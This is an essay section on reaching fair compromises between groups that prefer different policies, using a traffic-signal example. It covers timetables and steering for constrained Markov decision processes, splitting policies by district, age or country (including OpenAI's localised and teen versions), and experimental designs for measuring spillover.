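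*Dual-Regime Absorbing Markov Chain Theory in Remote Estimation* (Cosandal, Ulukus and Akar, 2026) applies steering to a sensor that reports to a distant monitor and may transmit in half of all time slots. One optimal deterministic policy transmits in 51.82% of slots and another in 47.26%, but none transmits in exactly 50%. Under both policies, the sensor waits until the monitor has been wrong for a certain number of slots before it transmits. They differ only in one of three situations, where that number is four under the first policy and five under the second. After each cycle, the steering rule picks the policy that moves the share of slots used so far towards 50%. In the long run, this means using the first policy about 60% of the time. In simulations, the share settled at the target about as quickly as each policy alone settled at its own rate.

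### What steering does when changes are costly

Steering is attractive for a city because it doesn't require knowing the payoffs of A and B in advance. But it controls only the number it tracks, which causes problems in the habits example.

Suppose c = 1 and each week the city runs A if group 1's average is below 6 and B otherwise. Starting with A, it soon settles into a repeating seven-week cycle, BAAABAA. Group 1 averages exactly 6, and group 2 averages 4.86, which is less than it would get from C. Each of the cycle's four changes lowers group 1's average, and the city makes up for this with extra weeks of A, so the whole loss from the changes falls on group 2.

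If the city instead chooses policies based on the gap between the two groups' totals, the losses cancel out of the comparison. Running B whenever group 1 is ahead, and A otherwise, produces the sequence ABABA, and both groups get 5.2. Checking the gap every four weeks instead of every week raises this to 5.8, because the city changes policy a quarter as often. So the parties have to agree on what the controller tracks and how often it checks, as well as on the target.

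### Memory in place of randomness

All three methods choose actions from a record of the past instead of flipping a coin. Altman and Shwartz's 1991 paper explains why this works. It considers, for each state, the fraction of visits on which the controller takes each action. If every policy settles into a single set of recurring states, these fractions determine how often each state and action occurs in the long run, and therefore the average payoffs. A coin that favours cars with probability 3/5 and a rotation that favours them on three visits in five produce the same fractions. Deterministic policies with memory can therefore achieve any long-run average payoffs that randomised policies can. Only the limit of the fractions matters, so the controller can use the wrong fractions for a while as it learns.

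The memory can be very small. ABABA needs a counter from one to five, and steering needs a running total and the time elapsed. If the designers treat the counter as part of the state, the timetable becomes a stationary policy that always does the same thing in the same state. *Optimal Constrained sc-LTL Planning in MDPs via Switching Policies* (2026) proves a similar result for systems that must complete one task while keeping the probability of another within a limit. Policies that depend on the full history do no better than policies that switch between stationary ones, and the switching policies become stationary once the state includes the progress on each task.

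A policy can also divide states instead of time, for example by running A when queues are long and B when they are short. This produces its own pattern of queues, so it isn't a mixture of A and B. Ortner proved in *Linear Dependence of Stationary Distributions in Ergodic Markov Decision Processes* that if one such combination earns less reward than both original policies, another must earn more than both. His theorem covers processes in which every policy keeps reaching every state. Because it concerns a single measure of reward, the better combination might favour one group. Still, designers who find a bad combination have good reason to look for a good one. They would also need to verify it, since safety proofs for A and B don't cover a policy that combines their rules.

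### Changes that cannot be undone

Suppose that running B for a week turns a main road into a park, and that no later council will turn it back. Any timetable that ever reaches B then has the long-run average of B alone, no matter how many years of A come first. Growing blocks and a counter can't help, because the city can't return to its old state.

Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving Target State-Action Frequencies in Multichain Average-Reward Markov Decision Processes*, solved such cases by reintroducing chance. Their policy starts with one stationary policy and can later switch permanently to a second. As Atia and colleagues describe it, a lottery at every step decides whether to switch. The parties have to specify the exact share of time for every state, the switch might never happen, and the controller needs a marker to record whether it has happened. Krass and Vrieze also showed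 that adding extra states and actions to the model turns the solution into a stationary policy, but that policy is still randomized.

Like a single draw, their method matches the target only in expectation. A city has only one run, so its actual result may differ from the expected one. *The Number of Trials Matters in Infinite-Horizon* (2024) studies this gap for goals that depend on how often a system visits each state, and finds that it varies with the structure of the process and the number of runs.

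A further problem is that the only optimal policy may violate Bellman's principle, which requires the rest of an optimal plan to be optimal from whatever state it has reached. *On constrained Markov decision processes*, a 1996 note, shows that this can happen when a process can get trapped in different sets of states and the limits apply to expected frequencies. In the city example, a plan that guarantees both groups 6 in expectation gives group 2 only 4 once the road has been chosen at random. Anyone who planned afresh from that point under the same guarantee would reject the rest of the plan. Limits on what happens in each run avoid this problem, but no policy could meet them here.

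If both groups discount the future, one irreversible change can carry out the bargain without chance. Suppose they discount by a factor of 0.9 a year. If the city runs A for nine years before building the park, A's discounted share is 0.613. Switching at the right point in the ninth year makes it exactly 0.6. This depends on the groups actually valuing the future that way and on the city sticking to the date.

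### One fixed rule without memory

The simplest controller follows one deterministic rule and has no memory. *Deterministic Policies for Constrained Reinforcement Learning in Polynomial Time* (McMahan, 2024) argues for predictable behaviour, using the example of a self-driving car that changes lanes at random. For the traffic signals, though, a controller without memory or randomness is limited to A, B and C, so the groups cannot reach the (6, 6) bargain.

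McMahan allows memory but wants a deterministic policy that meets its limits within a fixed number of steps, so a rotation doesn't have time to average out. His standard problem is to maximise expected reward while keeping a cost within a budget, such as finding the fastest fixed route a car can drive without running out of fuel. Linear programming quickly solves the expected-cost version when the policy can randomise, but the problem is NP-hard for deterministic policies, so nobody expects an algorithm that always finds the exact answer in a reasonable time.

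The difficulty resembles packing a bag with a weight limit. In each state the system might reach next, the controller can choose a better action that uses more of a shared budget or a worse one that uses less. Randomizing lets the controller take a fraction of the last item, so it can add items in order of value until the budget is used up. A deterministic controller has to take each item whole or leave it, and may have to search a huge number of combinations to find the best one.

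McMahan's algorithm finds a solution as close to the best as the designers want, in time that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem and the accuracy required:

1. It reverses the problem and looks for the cheapest policy that delivers a given amount of value.
2. It attaches to each state a demand, which is the value that the policy still has to deliver from there.
3. When the controller chooses an action, it also sets a demand for every state that might come next. The immediate reward plus the average of these demands must at least equal the current demand.
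4. It sets these demands one state at a time while keeping a running sum, as standard methods for packing problems do.
5. It rounds the demands, so that there are few enough of them to search.

The rounding affects only the value, so the policy never exceeds its budget. The result settled a question that had been open for nearly 25 years. But the method handles only one limit, and McMahan notes that with more than one of the standard limits, even finding an approximate answer is provably intractable. If the controller maximises one group's payoff and guarantees every other group a minimum, two groups need one limit and three groups need two.

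A city that plans to run its traffic signals for decades can mostly avoid this problem. It can compute the randomised optimum by linear programming and then replace the random choices with a rotation, and the error shrinks as the visits add up. The problem is hard when there is little time, as when a robot has to treat several people fairly on a single trip.

### Learning systems that keep accounts

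Systems that learn by trial and error can also steer several running averages towards a target point. In *Steering approaches to Pareto-optimal multiobjective reinforcement learning*, Vamplew, Issabekov and colleagues (2017) tested two learning algorithms that do this, and both did substantially better than deterministic policies without memory. One of them, Q-steering, also did much better than the other when the system had no information about which states recur. The researchers let a person view the Pareto frontier and move the target during learning, and they applied Q-steering to a home battery connected to solar panels.

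More recent work gives the learner a record of what each party has received. *Learning Fair Pareto-Optimal Policies in Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and Cao, 2025) uses a score that puts more weight on whoever has less. In its example, the worse-off party has a weight of 0.8 and the other 0.2. The parties have already received 10 and 0, and the system can now give them 0 and 10, or 5 each. If the score counts only the new amounts, the equal split scores 5 and the unequal one scores 2, so a system without a record would choose the equal split and leave the first party 10 ahead. If the score counts the totals, the unequal split brings both parties to 10 and scores 10, while the equal split brings them to 15 and 5 and scores 7.

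The paper proves that some policy with memory always scores at least as well as the best policy without it. Its 2026 version explains that a policy without memory acts only on the value still to come, while one with memory can also consider earlier value. Because a policy with memory can ignore that memory, the result doesn't show how large any gain will be.

The team tested three algorithms on three simulated tasks: protecting sea otters and the abalone they eat, collecting three kinds of resources on a grid, and showing advertisements for seven products. The first used the fairness score alone, the second added the record of past rewards, and the third added random choices as well. Averaged over five runs, all three algorithms scored higher on fairness than three existing methods. In the conservation task, adding the record improved the results, and adding random choices improved them further.

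That last result doesn't show that the lottery is needed. The theorem behind it applies the fairness score to expected totals, not realised ones, and the experiments didn't compare random choices with a deterministic rotation designed to produce the same averages.

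## Assigning different policies to regions or user groups

A city that runs policy A in some districts and policy B in others never has to switch between them, so it loses nothing to carry-over. How each group fares under such a split depends mainly on where its members live.

### Groups that live apart and groups that don't

Suppose all the drivers live north of a river and all the pedestrians and bus users live south of it. If the city runs A in the north and B in the south, the groups get payoffs of 8 and 9, which add up to 17. Under any lottery between A and B, the payoffs add up to 12. Each group gets its favourite policy in full, so they have nothing left to bargain about. Since a policy covers every situation and location is part of the situation, "A in the north, B in the south" is a fourth policy that was missing from the list.

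In the running example, though, every district has the same mix of residents. Running A in three districts out of five still gives each group an average of 6, but no individual resident gets 6. For as long as the agreement lasts, a driver in an A district gets 8 a week and a driver across the street in a B district gets 3, while pedestrians get 4 in A districts and 9 in B districts. If the city picks the districts by lot, each driver faces the same odds as in a single citywide draw, but each group's average is 6 whichever districts are picked.

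How bad this is depends on whether the city compares group averages or individual residents' payoffs. The product of the two group averages under the permanent split is 36, the same as for the timetable. But if the groups are equally large and the city takes the geometric mean of all residents' payoffs, the timetable scores 6, A everywhere 5.66, the permanent split 5.47 and C 5. By that measure, the city would do better to install A everywhere than to split.

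Most cities lie between these extremes. If A runs in the north, B runs in the south, and a fraction q of each group lives on the side that suits it, group 1 averages 3 + 5q and group 2 averages 4 + 5q. Both groups average more than 6 once q is above 0.6. Starting from an even mix, slightly more than one in five of the residents on the wrong side for them would have to move across the river to reach that point.

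### How much spillover a split can stand

People also leave their own districts, as when northerners work in the south. Let s be the fraction of each group's experience that comes from the other group's policy. If the groups live in entirely separate districts, the split gives them 8 − 5s and 9 − 5s.

| s | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 9 |
| 0.2 | 7 | 8 |
| 0.4 | 6 | 7 |
| 0.45 | 5.75 | 6.75 |
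| 0.5 | 5.5 | 6.5 |

The split is better than (6, 6) for both groups only if s is below 0.4. That limit comes from group 1, since group 2 benefits at any s below 0.6. Group 1, the drivers, is also more likely to exceed its limit, because drivers cover more ground than pedestrians.

When s is between 0.4 and 0.5, the split can still help because the two groups' payoffs add up to more than 12. The city can compensate group 1 by running A on both sides of the river some of the time. At s = 0.45, doing this one week in five and using the split in the other four gives each group 6.2. At s = 0.5, there is no gain because the split gives exactly what an even lottery would.

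In this model, living on the wrong side does as much damage as travelling to it. The break-even value of s falls from 0.4 to 0.375 if nine in ten residents live on the side that suits them, and to 0.25 if only seven in ten do. The model also assumes that effects are proportional to the time spent under each policy, so a driver who spends a fifth of her time under B loses a fifth of the difference between A and B. She could lose far more than that if a queue backs up over the bridge, which is one reason measuring s takes some care.

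In the city where every district has the same mix, spillover helps somewhat by narrowing the gap between drivers from different districts. Suppose residents spend half their time in their home district and the other half spread evenly over all five districts. Drivers who live in A districts then get 7 instead of 8, and drivers who live in B districts get 4.5 instead of 3. The average is still 6.

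### The decentralization theorem

Economists have studied much the same trade-off in asking which level of government should provide parks, schools and police. Wallace Oates's 1972 decentralization theorem covers services that don't affect other areas and that a central government can't provide more cheaply. For these services, giving each area the amount its own residents want is at least as good as giving every area the same amount.

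Spillovers weaken this result. Agrawal, Brueckner and Brülhart (2024) explain in *Fiscal Federalism in the Twenty-First Century* that a local government that counts only local benefits provides too little of anything its neighbours also use. The central government can correct this by subsidising local spending, at a higher rate where the spillover is larger. Without this subsidy, the choice between local and central provision depends on whether tastes differ enough between areas to outweigh the spillover.

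The loss in the traffic example has a different source from Oates's, which arises when two governments ignore each other. Northern drivers lose 5s because they drive through the south, and they would lose it even if one well-meaning planner ran both halves of the city. The city would suffer both losses if each half tuned its own controller and the north, for example, held cars back at the bridge to keep its own roads clear.

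A single authority could avoid the second loss by setting both policies and fitting each to its district. Oates assumed that a central government would provide the same level of public goods everywhere, but *Centralized versus decentralized provision of local public goods* (Besley and Coate, 2003) dropped that assumption. Without it, a benevolent central planner would always do at least as well as local governments, so any case for local control has to come from politics.

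In their model, two districts each elect a representative to a legislature that sets spending in both and divides the bill evenly. How badly this goes depends on the legislature:

- In an uncooperative legislature, one representative gets to decide, with each equally likely to be the one, and favours the home district.
- In a cooperative legislature, the representatives maximise their joint benefit. Voters respond by electing people who want more spending than they do themselves, because the other district pays half.

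Large spillovers soften both problems, since each district then benefits from what the other receives. Besley and Coate found that, for two identical districts, local control is better below a critical level of spillover and central control is better above it. By Oates's reasoning, central control of identical districts would never be worse. In the 1999 working paper's simulations of differing districts, the critical level rose as the districts' tastes diverged.

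More spillover usually favours central control, but not always. Koethenbuerger (2008), in *Revisiting the "Decentralization Theorem"*, showed that the gap between central and local control can shrink as spillovers grow if local governments spend more than the central one would. This exception doesn't arise in the traffic example, because payoffs fall steadily as s rises.

Besley and Coate's uncooperative legislature is a lottery because nobody knows in advance which district will hold power. A city council that reset the controller every year by majority vote could bring back the lottery that the split was supposed to remove. The parties can prevent this by writing the assignment, or the rule that produces it, into the original agreement.

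### Territory, age, institution or choice

A traffic signal system can divide people between policies only by location, because everyone at a junction sees the same lights. Software that deals with one person at a time can divide its users in other ways.

Assigning policies by age means that everybody passes through each group, so no one gets the less welcome policy for life. This works well where needs differ by age, but poorly where people simply have different preferences, since 15-year-olds disagree with one another about as much as adults do. A school or hospital can choose a policy for everyone inside it, and its staff can answer for the choice. But pupils and patients can't easily leave, and the choice may reflect the management's preferences rather than theirs.

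The remaining option is to let people sort themselves. In 1956 the economist Charles Tiebout suggested that residents would move to the communities whose services they liked, revealing their preferences without being asked. Agrawal and colleagues review the evidence, which is mixed. One study found that people moved into areas where toxic industrial pollution had fallen. Another found that incomes varied less within school districts in metropolitan areas with more districts. But a third found that communities had become more alike over time in taxes, spending and population. People choose a home for many reasons besides its public services. Changing a chatbot setting is much easier than moving, so software users could sort themselves much more thoroughly.

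With only four equal districts, the closest the city can get to three-fifths is half, which gives 5.5 and 6.5. It can remove the error by time-sharing in one district: two districts always run A, one always runs B, and the fourth runs A two weeks in five. Using more, smaller districts would also reduce the rounding error, but it would create more borders. A square district 4 km across has 19% of its area within 200 metres of the edge. Dividing it into sixteen equal squares raises that share to 64%, so alternating policies between small districts could push s above its limit.

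### Who decides which district gets what

Even if exactly three districts are assigned A, which three are chosen can matter more than whether the city uses a lottery or a timetable. Suppose the five districts have equal populations and each group makes up half the city, but the share of drivers varies by district.

| District | Drivers among residents | Best assignment | Worst assignment |
|---|---|---|---|
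| 1 | 80% | A | B |
| 2 | 65% | A | B |
| 3 | 50% | A | A |
| 4 | 35% | B | A |
| 5 | 20% | B | A |
| Average payoff, each group | | 6.9 | 5.1 |

Both assignments satisfy the agreed shares, but one gives both groups 6.9 and the other leaves them barely better off than C. Picking three districts at random gives 6 on average, so a city that knows where its drivers live loses 0.9 points a week if it draws lots instead of using the better assignment.

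Letting each district vote produces the best assignment here, provided the tie in district 3 goes to A. But if drivers had a 55% majority in every district, every district would vote for A and group 2 would get 4. Votes can therefore decide which districts run A, as long as the number is fixed in the agreement. For example, the city could rank the districts by their vote for A and give A to the top three.

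Under the best assignment, 22% of drivers still live in B districts and get 3 a week, and 42% of pedestrians get 4. The city can spread this burden by rotating the policies among the districts. In the simplest version, every district follows the cycle ABABA but starts at a different point.

| | Week 1 | Week 2 | Week 3 | Week 4 | Week 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| District 1 | A | B | A | B | A |
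| District 2 | B | A | B | A | A |
| District 3 | A | B | A | A | B |
| District 4 | B | A | A | B | A |
| District 5 | A | A | B | A | B |

In any given week, three districts run A, and each district runs A three weeks in five. In the evenly mixed city, each group averages 6 every week, and each resident averages 6 over the cycle. Neither group goes first, although some districts do. This also works with longer blocks. If changes are costly and the city wants 12 weeks of A followed by 8 of B, it can start each district four weeks after the previous one, and three districts will always be running A.

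Full rotation brings back the losses from switching. It also makes no use of what the city knows about its residents, so in the unevenly mixed city both groups' averages fall from 6.9 to 6. Under a partial rotation, district 1 always runs A, district 5 always runs B, and the middle three take turns so that two of them run A at any time. Both groups then average 6.6. The share of drivers who live permanently under B drops to 8%, as does the share of pedestrians who live permanently under A.

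### What OpenAI varies by country and by age

AI companies already vary their models' behaviour between groups of users. OpenAI has described two such splits, one by country and one by age. Both leave some rules fixed, because OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), its public document on how its models should behave, includes "red-line principles" that cover every deployment.

OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (February 2026) explains what may differ between countries. The company was piloting a version of ChatGPT for students in Estonia that incorporates local curricula and teaching methods, and was exploring pilots elsewhere. Localisation may change language or tone, but not "the substance or balance of facts presented". If a country's law requires ChatGPT to leave something out, ChatGPT has to tell the user in each affected response what type of information is missing and why.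 OpenAI promises the same openness about anything it adds. Its red lines rule out, among other things, helping with mass surveillance or persecution, even if a government wants it.

OpenAI introduced the split by age in December 2025. According to its *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025), users aged 13 to 17 get a version that encourages them to seek support offline and takes more care with subjects such as self-harm, sexual or romantic roleplay, dangerous activities and body image. OpenAI justifies the difference by citing teenagers' developmental needs, and it consulted the American Psychological Association on a draft. OpenAI has since published teen safety policies that outside developers can use in their own products.

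Splitting users by age requires a way to determine their age. OpenAI was starting to roll out a model that predicts it. When the prediction is uncertain, the user gets the under-18 version, so some adults get the wrong policy until they verify their age. Both groups are large. Ofcom's *Eight in 10 UK children now using AI chatbots* (2026) reports that two-thirds of adults use them too.

Neither split implements a bargain. The number of people under each version depends on how many students or teenagers there are, rather than on a negotiated share. Laws, school curricula and the needs of the young determine how the versions differ, and OpenAI decides how to apply them. Bargained splits can use the same structure, in which common limits apply everywhere and the versions differ only within them. The city's policies A and B have this structure, since both satisfy one safety specification.

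### One policy for each person

At its limit, population splitting gives each user their own policy, an approach called personalised alignment. The argument for it is the (8, 9) outcome. If an assistant's treatment of its user affects nobody else, each user can have exactly what they want, and any compromise between users is a pure loss. Personalisation also removes the need to compute target shares or make users wait their turn.

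A second argument concerns who should choose. OpenAI says it lets users and developers direct its models because it values autonomy and intellectual freedom. If it trained models to obey only the instructions it considered good for society, it says, it would be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". A company that picks a single compromise for a billion people is in a similar position, even if the compromise is fair.

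However, much of what an assistant does affects people other than its user. A navigation app that does whatever its driver wants will send cars down quiet streets, whose residents have no say in its settings. If personal assistants wrote most job applications or political messages, one user's choice of an aggressive style would change what everyone else has to deal with. In the traffic example, these cases correspond to a large s, where letting everyone have their favourite policy can leave both sides worse off than a compromise would.

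People may also choose badly for themselves. A lonely user might pick the assistant that flatters most, or one that never disagrees about politics, and regret it later. OpenAI's rule that customisation can't change the balance of facts partly addresses this, because it lets users choose the assistant's manner while everyone gets the same facts. Individual choice also makes safety harder to guarantee. Engineers can prove two traffic policies safe, but not a million separately, so they would have to prove that every setting a user can reach stays within the specification.

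These objections matter much less for behaviour that affects almost nobody but the user, such as how formal an assistant is, than for behaviour that affects everyone, such as its willingness to help with a weapon. A developer can therefore sort behaviours by whom they affect, leave the first kind to users, and either bargain over the second or set a single policy for it. Some behaviours, such as political persuasion, fall in between and are hard to sort.

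### Crossing the line

A split only holds if people stay in their assigned groups. Britain provided a large natural test in July 2025, when its Online Safety Act began requiring services likely to be used by children to check ages. Ofcom's *Report on the use of age assurance* counted more than 69 million age checks across 32 services by the end of that year.

Users can get around the checks with a VPN, an app that can make them appear to be in another country. According to Ofcom figures reported by The Independent, about 650,000 people used VPNs daily before 25 July, and more than 1.4 million did at the peak in mid-August. The number had fallen to 900,000 by November, according to *Children’s circumvention behaviours online*, a British government study from 2026. Most of the surge was temporary, but use remained nearly 40% above its earlier level. Pornhub's unique visitors in the UK also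 fell by 31% in a month that summer. Some of them may have stopped visiting, and others may have used a VPN and been counted as visitors from abroad.

These figures show that hundreds of thousands of people will change their apparent location within weeks if a border between policies gives them a reason to. They don't measure how many children evaded the checks, because they cover users of all ages, many adults also prefer not to show identification to a pornography site, and VPNs have other uses. TechRadar's *No, it's not age verification* reports that privacy is the main reason UK children give for using a VPN.

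Whether crossing over matters depends on the purpose of the split. If the split only serves people's preferences, someone who crosses over has corrected a bad assignment. If it protects the person who crosses, as an age limit does, crossing defeats the purpose. In the city, crossing affects other people. If a quarter of the drivers who live in B districts start driving through A districts instead, car traffic in the A districts rises by about a sixth, and the payoffs of 8 and 4 that the groups bargained over no longer hold under A.

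### Do people object to being split?

The groups might accept both A and B and still dislike dividing the city between them. Meyer, Heck and colleagues (2019), in *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, found something like this in 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In the first, people read about a hospital director who wanted doctors to follow a safety checklist. One group read that the director printed it on every doctor's badge, another that the director hung posters of it in every room, and a third that the director randomly assigned patients to one or the other to find out which worked better. On a 1-to-5 scale of appropriateness, the badges averaged 3.93, the posters 4.35 and the experiment 2.74. In a scenario about self-driving car design, 12% of participants objected to one policy, 19% to the other and 28% to testing them against each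 other.

Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019), in *Experimentation Aversion*, replied that people can object more to an experiment than to either policy in it, even if nobody minds experiments. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and a different 30% can't eat peanuts, then 30% would object to a dessert with dairy and 30% to one with peanuts, but 60% would object to being given one of the two at random. They argued that the experiment should instead be compared with whichever policy each person likes least.

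Meyer's participants each rated only one option, so Dietvorst and colleagues estimated the rating of the least-liked policy by pairing answers from different people. In the seven scenarios they re-analysed, the experiments averaged 3.48 and the least-liked policies 3.44. They left out the hospital scenario and one about blood-pressure drugs because they considered the descriptions unfair to the experiment. The same three researchers had already reported in *Critical condition* that people found company experiments at least as acceptable as the worst policy in them.

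Meyer's team then asked 1,955 new participants to rate all three options. In *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments they compare*, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020) reported that people rated the experiment below their own least-liked policy in four of five scenarios. This answers the dessert argument in those four scenarios. The exception was self-driving cars, where the experiment averaged 3.62 and the least-liked policy 3.31. Across the scenarios, 44% of participants ranked the experiment last and 37% ranked it first.

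Mazar, Elbaek and Mitkidis (2023) replicated one of the original studies of experiment aversion, but found no consistent effect in six modified versions and concluded that the aversion doesn't generalise. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the modified versions changed too many things at once to show why the effect had disappeared.

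The most useful scenario for a city is a walk-in clinic where some doctors prescribe drug A, others prescribe drug B, and patients see whoever is free, so chance already decides which drug they get. Heck's participants still rated a doctor who prescribed one drug to everybody higher (about 3.9) than one who assigned the drugs at random as an experiment (3.5). They seem to have minded the experiment more than the unequal treatment. Meyer and colleagues collected comments that fit this reading. Of the people who judged an experiment, 24% complained about experimenting on people and 18% about missing consent or notice, but very few complained about randomisation.

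A split that the parties have negotiated and announced should provoke less of this, because it has their consent and isn't an experiment. This is a guess, since none of these studies asked about a lasting or negotiated division. Either way, the dessert example applies to the city. Suppose 30% of residents can't stand A, another 30% can't stand B, and the city is divided in half at random. Only 30% of residents will get a policy they can't stand, but all 60% have reason to oppose the plan until they know which half they will be in. Publishing the assignment along with the proposal would remove that worry for those who will get the policy they can accept.

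## Measuring spillovers between groups and periods

Dividing the city between A and B makes sense only if s, the fraction of a group's experience that comes from the other group's policy, is below its break-even value. To estimate s, the city has to try the policies and compare the results, but the spillover it wants to measure distorts the comparison.

Suppose the city runs A in some districts and B in others. Under A, the signals hold cars back on side streets to keep the main roads moving, and some drivers avoid the wait by cutting through a neighbouring B district. Shorter queues raise the average score of drivers in the A district from 8 to 8.5, and the extra traffic lowers the average in the B district from 3 to 2. A therefore looks 6.5 points better for drivers than B. The difference between running A everywhere and running B everywhere would be only 5 points, because there would be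 no B district for drivers under A to cut through.

Spillover can also make the difference look too small. If residents of each kind of district spend a fifth of their time in the other kind, drivers average 7 and 4, a difference of only 3. Statisticians call both cases interference between units, and the usual methods for analysing experiments assume it doesn't happen.

Comparing periods has a similar problem. If each group gets 1 point less in the first week after a change, group 2 gets 8 in every B week under ABABA, so the city never observes the 9 that group 2 would get from B once travellers had adapted.

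Three kinds of experiment deal with spillovers by randomising clusters of units, the share of units treated within each cluster, or blocks of time. *Choosing Online Experiment Designs under Interference in Ads, Recommendations, and Member-Experience Systems* (2026) found that the best choice depends on how the spillover arises.

### Assigning whole clusters

A cluster is a set of units that mostly affect one another, such as a neighbourhood whose residents rarely leave it. The city randomly assigns policy A or B to each whole cluster. If no spillover crosses the borders, the difference between A clusters and B clusters estimates the total effect, meaning the effect of running A everywhere instead of B everywhere. Larger clusters keep more spillover inside but leave the city fewer clusters to compare.

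*Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Experiments Using Cluster Randomization* (Holtz, Lobel and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment on the rental site Airbnb that measured how much clustering changes the estimated effect of a fee increase. For six days in March 2019, Airbnb raised guests' fees on about half of 2.6 million listings and lowered them on the rest. It assigned about a quarter of the listings individually and the others in clusters of up to 1,000. Higher fees appeared to reduce bookings by 0.345 per listing with individual assignment and by 0.277 with clusters. About 20% of the first estimate was therefore due to interference, give or take 9 percentage points.

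The likely reason is that guests who saw a mixture of fees chose the cheaper listings over the expensive ones, a shift that couldn't happen if every fee rose. Some guests still compared listings from different clusters, so 20% is a lower bound. Clustering also reduced precision. The clustered part of the experiment was only about as precise as the other part, despite having three times as many listings.

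Airbnb formed the clusters by grouping listings that people tended to view in the same search session. Holtz and colleagues judge a set of clusters by the total spillover between listings in different clusters, using shared viewing as a stand-in because nobody observes that spillover directly. Clustering removed 26% of the estimate in areas where the Airbnb clusters fitted viewing habits better and 15% elsewhere, but this difference was not statistically significant. A city could similarly count trips between neighbourhoods and draw borders where few trips cross.

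### Spillover through shared data

Policies that learn can affect each other even if their users never meet. Brennan, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Reducing Symbiosis Bias Through Better A/B Tests of Recommendation Algorithms*, studied a recommender system with millions of users. An experiment covering 25% of users assigned whole countries to one of two versions, which both learned from the same pool of data. The treated countries were given more recently published content. People in the untreated countries also watched more recent content, and the increase was larger where their tastes overlapped more with those of treated countries. Overlap made almost no difference among the treated countries, so the influence ran mainly from treated to untreated countries.

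The evidence is a correlation across countries, which Brennan and colleagues acknowledge isn't a rigorous estimate of how much clustering helps. They also simulated a remedy in which each version learns only from its own users. This reduced the bias but introduced another, because an algorithm with less data performs worse. The same tradeoff would arise with a traffic controller that learns from the whole city.

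A small trial limits this kind of spillover. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) describes a field experiment in which only 10% of users received the new version and the platform updated its models in batches. The small share and the batch updates both reduce the new version's influence on other users without eliminating it. But a negotiated split might put 40% of users under one policy and 60% under the other, so a 10% trial could badly understate the eventual spillover.

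No published field estimate of spillover between users of a deployed AI assistant appears to exist. The closest work is theoretical and concerns carry-over within one person's use. Li (2026), in *When Both Sides Adapt*, gives an example in which two models each produce a usable reply to 90% of routine requests. On difficult requests, the better model succeeds 70% of the time and the worse one 30%. The better model's first replies are also more impressive, so most of its users go on to ask for something difficult. Over two rounds, the better model's success rate is 81% and the worse model's is 87%.

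A city that split its residents between two assistants and compared success rates could pick the worse one. Li recommends also reporting which tasks people attempt and how well the model does on each. The analysis assumes that users don't affect one another, although Li notes that in practice they may learn from each other.

### Varying the share within each cluster

Assigning whole clusters shows what happens when everybody nearby has the same policy, but under a split, many people live near others who have a different one. Michael Hudgens and Elizabeth Halloran proposed a two-stage design for this situation in 2008. The city first draws lots to decide what share of each cluster's neighbourhoods will run A, and then draws lots within each cluster to choose which ones.

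Suppose a cluster is a borough, and residents spend half their time in their own neighbourhood and half spread evenly over the borough. Drivers' average payoffs would then be:

| | A in 20% of the borough | A in 80% of the borough |
|---|---|---|
| Drivers who live under A | 6.0 | 7.5 |
| Drivers who live under B | 3.5 | 5.0 |

The difference down each column is the direct effect, which is the 2.5 a driver gains from living under A while the surroundings stay the same. The difference along each row is the indirect effect, the gain from having more of A nearby. It is 1.5 for an extra 60% of the borough, which implies 2.5 for an extra 100%. Adding the two gives a total effect of 5. A comparison of neighbours within one borough would have found only the direct effect, which is half the total.

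The design assumes that boroughs don't affect one another. Researchers usually also assume that only the share of neighbourhoods under A matters, not which ones they are. Without this second assumption, researchers can still estimate the effects, but *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects* (2020) explains that there is no valid way to calculate the uncertainty of the estimates. The second assumption is doubtful for traffic, since a neighbourhood on the main road into town affects far more people than a cul-de-sac.

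*Maternal and child health intervention to promote behaviour change* describes a trial in Honduras that used this design. The researchers chose by lot what share of households to treat in each group of villages, then chose the households by lot. They assumed that families could influence others in their own village but not in other villages. Boroughs share roads, so a city would need to leave wide gaps between the boroughs it uses or choose ones separated by a river or a park.

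Shares that are far apart, such as 20% and 80%, make the indirect effect easier to detect. If the city expects to run A in 60% of its area, it should also test that share, so that it doesn't have to assume the effect grows linearly with the share. It also has to consider how the areas would be laid out. *Analyzing two-stage experiments in the presence of interference* (2016) points out that the overall effect of such a programme is defined only for a particular way of assigning people. At the same share, scattering A neighbourhoods at random could produce much more spillover than a north–south split, because it creates many borders instead of one.

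### Alternating the whole city

In a switchback experiment, a coin toss decides which policy a whole city runs during each block of time. Everyone has the same policy at any given moment, so spillovers between districts can't distort the comparison. *Spectral Design of Random-Duration Switchbacks* (2026) traces the method to farming experiments in the 1930s. *Powerful Switchback Experiments* (2026) reports that companies including DoorDash and Lyft now use it.

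Bojinov, Simchi-Levi and Zhao (2020), in *Design and Analysis of Switchback Experiments*, worked out how long the blocks should be. They estimate the average difference between always running A and always running B. Their main assumption is that a policy's effects disappear after m periods. A week of A then shows what permanent A is like if the city also ran A in the previous m weeks, and the same holds for B. The estimate uses only these weeks, and weights each one by the inverse of the probability that the coin tosses would produce that run of A or B.

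The city rarely gets a long enough run of one policy if it tosses the coin too often, and it has few independent blocks if it tosses too seldom. Bojinov and colleagues proved that the best compromise, judged by the worst case, is to toss a fair coin for each block and make the blocks as long as the carry-over, except for the first and last, which should be twice as long. A twelve-week experiment with a two-week carry-over would have blocks of weeks 1–4, 5–6, 7–8 and 9–12. In a simulation with 120 periods and a carry-over of two, tossing the coin every period increased the worst-case variance by about a quarter.

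Underestimating how long effects carry over is worse than overestimating it. In another simulation, effects lasted two periods and the true difference was 3. When the researchers assumed a carry-over of one period, their estimates averaged 2. When they assumed three periods, the estimates averaged 3, but the variance was 50% higher.

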